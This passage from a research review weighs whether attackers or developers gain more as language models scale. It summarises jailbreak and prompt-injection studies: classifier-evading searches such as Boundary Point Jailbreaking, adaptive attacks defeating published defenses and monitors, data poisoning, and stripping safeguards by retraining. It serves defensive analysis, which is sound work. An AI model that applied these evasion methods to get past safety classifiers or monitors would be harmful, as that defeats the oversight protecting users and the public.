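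However, larger models shifted the whole curve toward the defender. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

A simple formula combines the two findings:

*A* = *k*(*N*) · *D*^*s*

*A* is the computation the attacker needs, *D* is the computation used for adversarial training, and *N* is now the number of parameters. The exponent *s* is the slope of the curve, and *k* is its height, which rises with model size. Suppose *s* is 0.5. If the developer doubles *D*, *A* rises only 1.41 times. For *A* to double too, *k* must rise 1.41 times, which requires a larger model. If the developer increases *D* 100 times, *k* must rise tenfold for *A* to keep pace.

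Part of any rise in *k* is just the cost of running a larger model. A model with four times the parameters takes four times the computation for each step of an attack, and four times for each round of training. Suppose larger models gain no more robustness from a round of training than small ones do, so that the number of attack steps needed after *R* rounds is proportional to *R*^*s* at every size. Then *A* is proportional to *N*·*R*^*s* and *D* to *N*·*R*, and eliminating *R* gives

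*A* ∝ *N*^(1−*s*) · *D*^*s*

With *s* at 0.5, a model four times as large would have twice the *k* without being any harder to fool.

The spam classifiers in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* give a rough way to remove this effect. Each round takes computation in proportion to model size, so the 0.60 exponent for total computation implies that the number of rounds needed fell as size to the power −0.40. If the slope is 0.5, an attacker would need about 1.6 times as many steps against a model ten times as large that was trained for the same number of rounds. The margin of error on the 0.60 exponent puts that figure between about 1.3 and 2, so size gives a real but modest advantage in these data.

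Whether developers gain more than attackers also depends on how fast adversarial training budgets grow. One natural policy is to use a fixed share of pretraining computation for adversarial training. In the Pythia family, where every model was trained on the same text, this makes the adversarial training budget proportional to model size. If developers also increase the amount of text in proportion to model size, both pretraining computation and the adversarial training budget grow as the square of model size. The table applies the same rough estimates to a model ten times as large.

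| Training budget grows with | Developer's computation | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 10 times | 16 times |
| Square of model size | 100 times | 50 times |

In the bottom row, the balance shifts toward the attacker because the developer's costs grow twice as fast. But the attacker's costs also rise much more than in the top row. A developer that can afford the training may reasonably care more about the attacker's total cost than about the ratio.

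### How far the trend can be extended

The effort needed to make a model robust is a sum over many weaknesses, so a trend that looks favorable among small classifiers can reverse in larger models. Suppose that fixing one weakness takes 100·*n*^0.5 units of effort, where *n* is size relative to the smallest model, and fixing another takes *n*^1.5. The total effort grows more slowly than model size until *n* = 100, and faster after that.

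| Relative size | Slow-growing cost | Fast-growing cost | Total | Prediction from the two smallest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 316 | 32 | 348 | 348 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,198 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 31,623 | 34,785 | 4,126 |

Someone who tested only the two smallest models would conclude that cost grows roughly as the square root of size, and would underestimate the cost at 1,000 times the size by a factor of eight. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that the error is always an underestimate when the total is a sum of such power laws with fixed exponents. As models grow, the fastest-growing cost eventually dominates, however small it was at first. The assumption of fixed exponents may fail, since new training methods can change them, but the proof is still a good reason not to extend a line fitted to small classifiers to models hundreds of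 times larger.

The estimates for spam classifiers also assume the same attack at every model size. Real attackers get more computation and better methods over time, so a proper test would scale the attacker along with the target.

On the other hand, the curves could understate what developers gain. Howe and colleagues point out that their method of finding training attacks, which tries out token after token, is inefficient. Newer methods instead search for harmful changes in the model's internal activity, and could give developers more robustness for the same computation. The curves also leave out the other defenses that developers combine with adversarial training.

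### Paying once or paying every time

The curves compare the full compute used for training with the compute used for one attack on one input. But training a model once protects every user, while the attacker in these experiments has to search for a new string for each email.

On Howe and colleagues' schedule, adversarially training the largest Pythia model takes about 41,600 search steps (five rounds of 200 examples, with an average of about 42 steps per attack). A strong attack on one email takes 128 steps, so the training takes about as many steps as attacking 325 emails. A popular spam filter would face far more attempts than that. If every attack has to start from scratch, the developer's position is much better than one would infer from the slopes.

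Attackers don't usually start from scratch, though. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak template, and Google's researchers looked for triggers that would work in many different conversations with Gemini. Attackers can even run the search on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized strings against a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them on one with 8 billion. The strings succeeded on 15% of harmful requests, and further searching on the small model hardly helped. That rate may be enough for an attacker with hundreds of requests, though it is low for one who needs a particular request to work.

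A developer can respond to a reused attack with a fix that reaches every user at once. How much attackers gain then depends largely on how long the attack circulates before the developer notices it. If a model's parameters are public, the developer can't force anyone to install a fix.

### What it costs to break a larger model

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues published a more detailed estimate of the computation attackers need, using the three sizes of Qwen2.5 whose vulnerability they had compared. They counted the arithmetic operations each attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives the averages per request for the smallest and largest models, in trillions of operations.

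| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internals | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Published templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

They conclude that size protects models well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against attacks that need little. But most of the extra compute in the search goes to running a larger model. The search takes 20 times as much compute against a model 14 times as large, so greater resistance has to account for only a factor of about 1.4.

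The true factor is probably somewhat higher. After each step, a separate model with 8 billion parameters checks whether the attack has worked, and this check takes the same compute whatever the size of the target. A step against the larger model therefore takes less than 14 times as much compute, so extra steps account for more of the increase. The estimates are also coarse, because the researchers measured success only after 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps.

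For templates, the check takes most of the computation in each try, so most of the 2.8-fold increase must come from the attacker needing more tries. Measured in tries rather than computation, size seems to have given roughly as much protection against the attack that takes little computation as against the one that takes a lot. The difference between 20 and 2.8 mostly reflects who runs the model, since an attacker who uses a free chat service doesn't pay to run the target.

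Even the most demanding of these attacks takes little compute. On a single graphics chip, the search took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. A twentyfold increase from so low a base would deter few people.

The study also compared an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to a version with extra safety training. The training increased the resources needed for the rewriting attack by 43% and for templates by 16%. But it made the search more effective, raising its success rate within ten steps from 36% of requests to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while the search produces strings of odd tokens. Attackers can choose whichever method the training didn't cover. None of these attacks adapted to the defense, so a determined attacker may need fewer resources.

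### What attackers gain

A jailbreak often makes a model worse at its task. If the attacker hides a question in a cipher, for example, the model has to decode it, reason about it and perhaps encode the answer, and it may make mistakes. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax.

More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks. They asked multiple-choice biology and science questions as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and used the best of ten prompting methods for each jailbreak. On average, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. In percentage points of accuracy, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1.

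Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and models that decoded a question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly.

A falling attack success rate can therefore overstate a developer's progress. A jailbroken Haiku keeps about 67% of its performance and a jailbroken Opus about 92%. Attacks on Opus would have to succeed 28% less often than attacks on Haiku for the average attempt to extract the same share of the model's ability, and Opus has more ability to extract.

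The study is limited to one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers that Anthropic now uses to screen conversations. The jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a few of them reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

But one attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, combined a high success rate with almost no loss of model performance. It automatically searches for strings that mislead the screening classifier and leave the question unchanged. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance. A single search produced 135 usable strings.

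Published defenses have also done poorly against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Their success rate was lower, at 71%, against PIGuard, which detects prompt injections. It was 76% against MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes suspicious actions, but rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

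Their results also weaken some of the evidence that larger models gain more from training. Meta-SecAlign, the recipe for resisting prompt injection that seemed to help a larger Qwen model more, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Larger models' extra gain on a fixed set of attacks may matter little if a better search defeats the whole defense. Nasr and colleagues think adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if developers search for new attacks during training, as Howe and colleagues did, and then only against the kinds of attack they search for.

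Several of the automated attacks used a language model to propose changes, so better models should improve them. People are still ahead. In a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one of the competition's more than 500 human participants succeeded in every scenario. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

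Attackers can also gain through poisoning, since they have not needed more poisoned documents for larger models than for small ones, and larger models sometimes learn the planted behavior more thoroughly.

### What developers gain

Developers can run the same searches, as OpenAI did for Atlas and Google did for Gemini. As models improve, they should find more attacks and write better examples of the correct response, so developers can train on far more kinds of attack than their staff could invent.

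Developers have some advantages in this search. They can use a new model's internals, which outsiders can't see unless the company releases the parameters, and they can attack the model for months before anyone else has access. They may also benefit if attackers search with similar models, because the two sides' discoveries may then overlap more than those of human experts with different habits. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap helps the defender. In their example with 10 flaws, two independent searches that each find five leave an average of 2.5 zero-days, which are flaws only the attacker found. If both searches find the same five, none are left.

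Better models can also monitor conversations and spot new attacks. A monitor only has to recognize when something has gone wrong, not make the main model robust. But monitors are models too, and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, including several used together, but say detectors are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Developers can then patch what the monitors find. Quick patches are probably part of why UK AISI's experts needed hours instead of minutes to jailbreak a newer system for biological misuse.

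Rising capability may do more to secure ordinary software than to secure language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a proposal to use AI to rewrite large codebases to be more secure. Programmers can find and replace a flawed line of code, but nobody can yet identify the parameters that make a model vulnerable to a jailbreak and correct only those.

### Optimists and pessimists

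Howe and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that developers could eventually have the advantage if larger models keep shifting the curves. Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers, whose ability is fixed, to become less effective as models improve. They also cite a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems become impossible to jailbreak, but note that it lacks empirical evidence.

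*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives a more limited reason for optimism, from contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When scoring required defenders to keep their services running, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The contests lasted only 15 minutes, which was often too short for attacks with several stages, so longer ones might have favored attackers. The difference could also be large even though it wasn't statistically significant.

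Position papers summarized in *Cybersecurity AI* argue that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to stop them all. Attackers also lose little when they fail, so they can try again. Defenders have to fix flaws without interrupting a service, which can take a long time. These papers are about hacking, but the first two points apply equally well to jailbreaks.

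OpenAI is closer to the pessimists, since it doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites Wei and colleagues' argument that scaling alone can't fix the weaknesses of safety training, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Zhu and colleagues recommend that when developers argue a model is safe to release, they not count on jailbreaks making it less useful.

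The optimists and pessimists partly have different attackers in mind. If attackers' abilities stay fixed, better models should become harder for them to fool. But attackers can also use better models, including open ones. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safeguards from their attacking models by retraining them on about 1,500 harmful examples. Attackers who use open models will be at a disadvantage only while those models are less capable than the models they attack, and human ingenuity can partly offset that disadvantage.

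They may also have different periods in mind. Under offensive-then-defensive scaling, attackers could be ahead today and developers could catch up later, once developers have covered most kinds of attack. The results of adaptive attacks fit the early part of that pattern, but they fit a permanent attacker advantage equally well. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure the compute curves again on much larger models that write answers, with attackers who also improve.

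The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between developers and attackers as uncertain and partly a matter of choice, since it depends on who gets access to models, which research gets funded and what standards developers must meet before deployment. Access matters a great deal for the attacks described here, because a company that keeps a model's parameters private prevents outsiders from searching its internals or retraining it, and can still patch the model after release.
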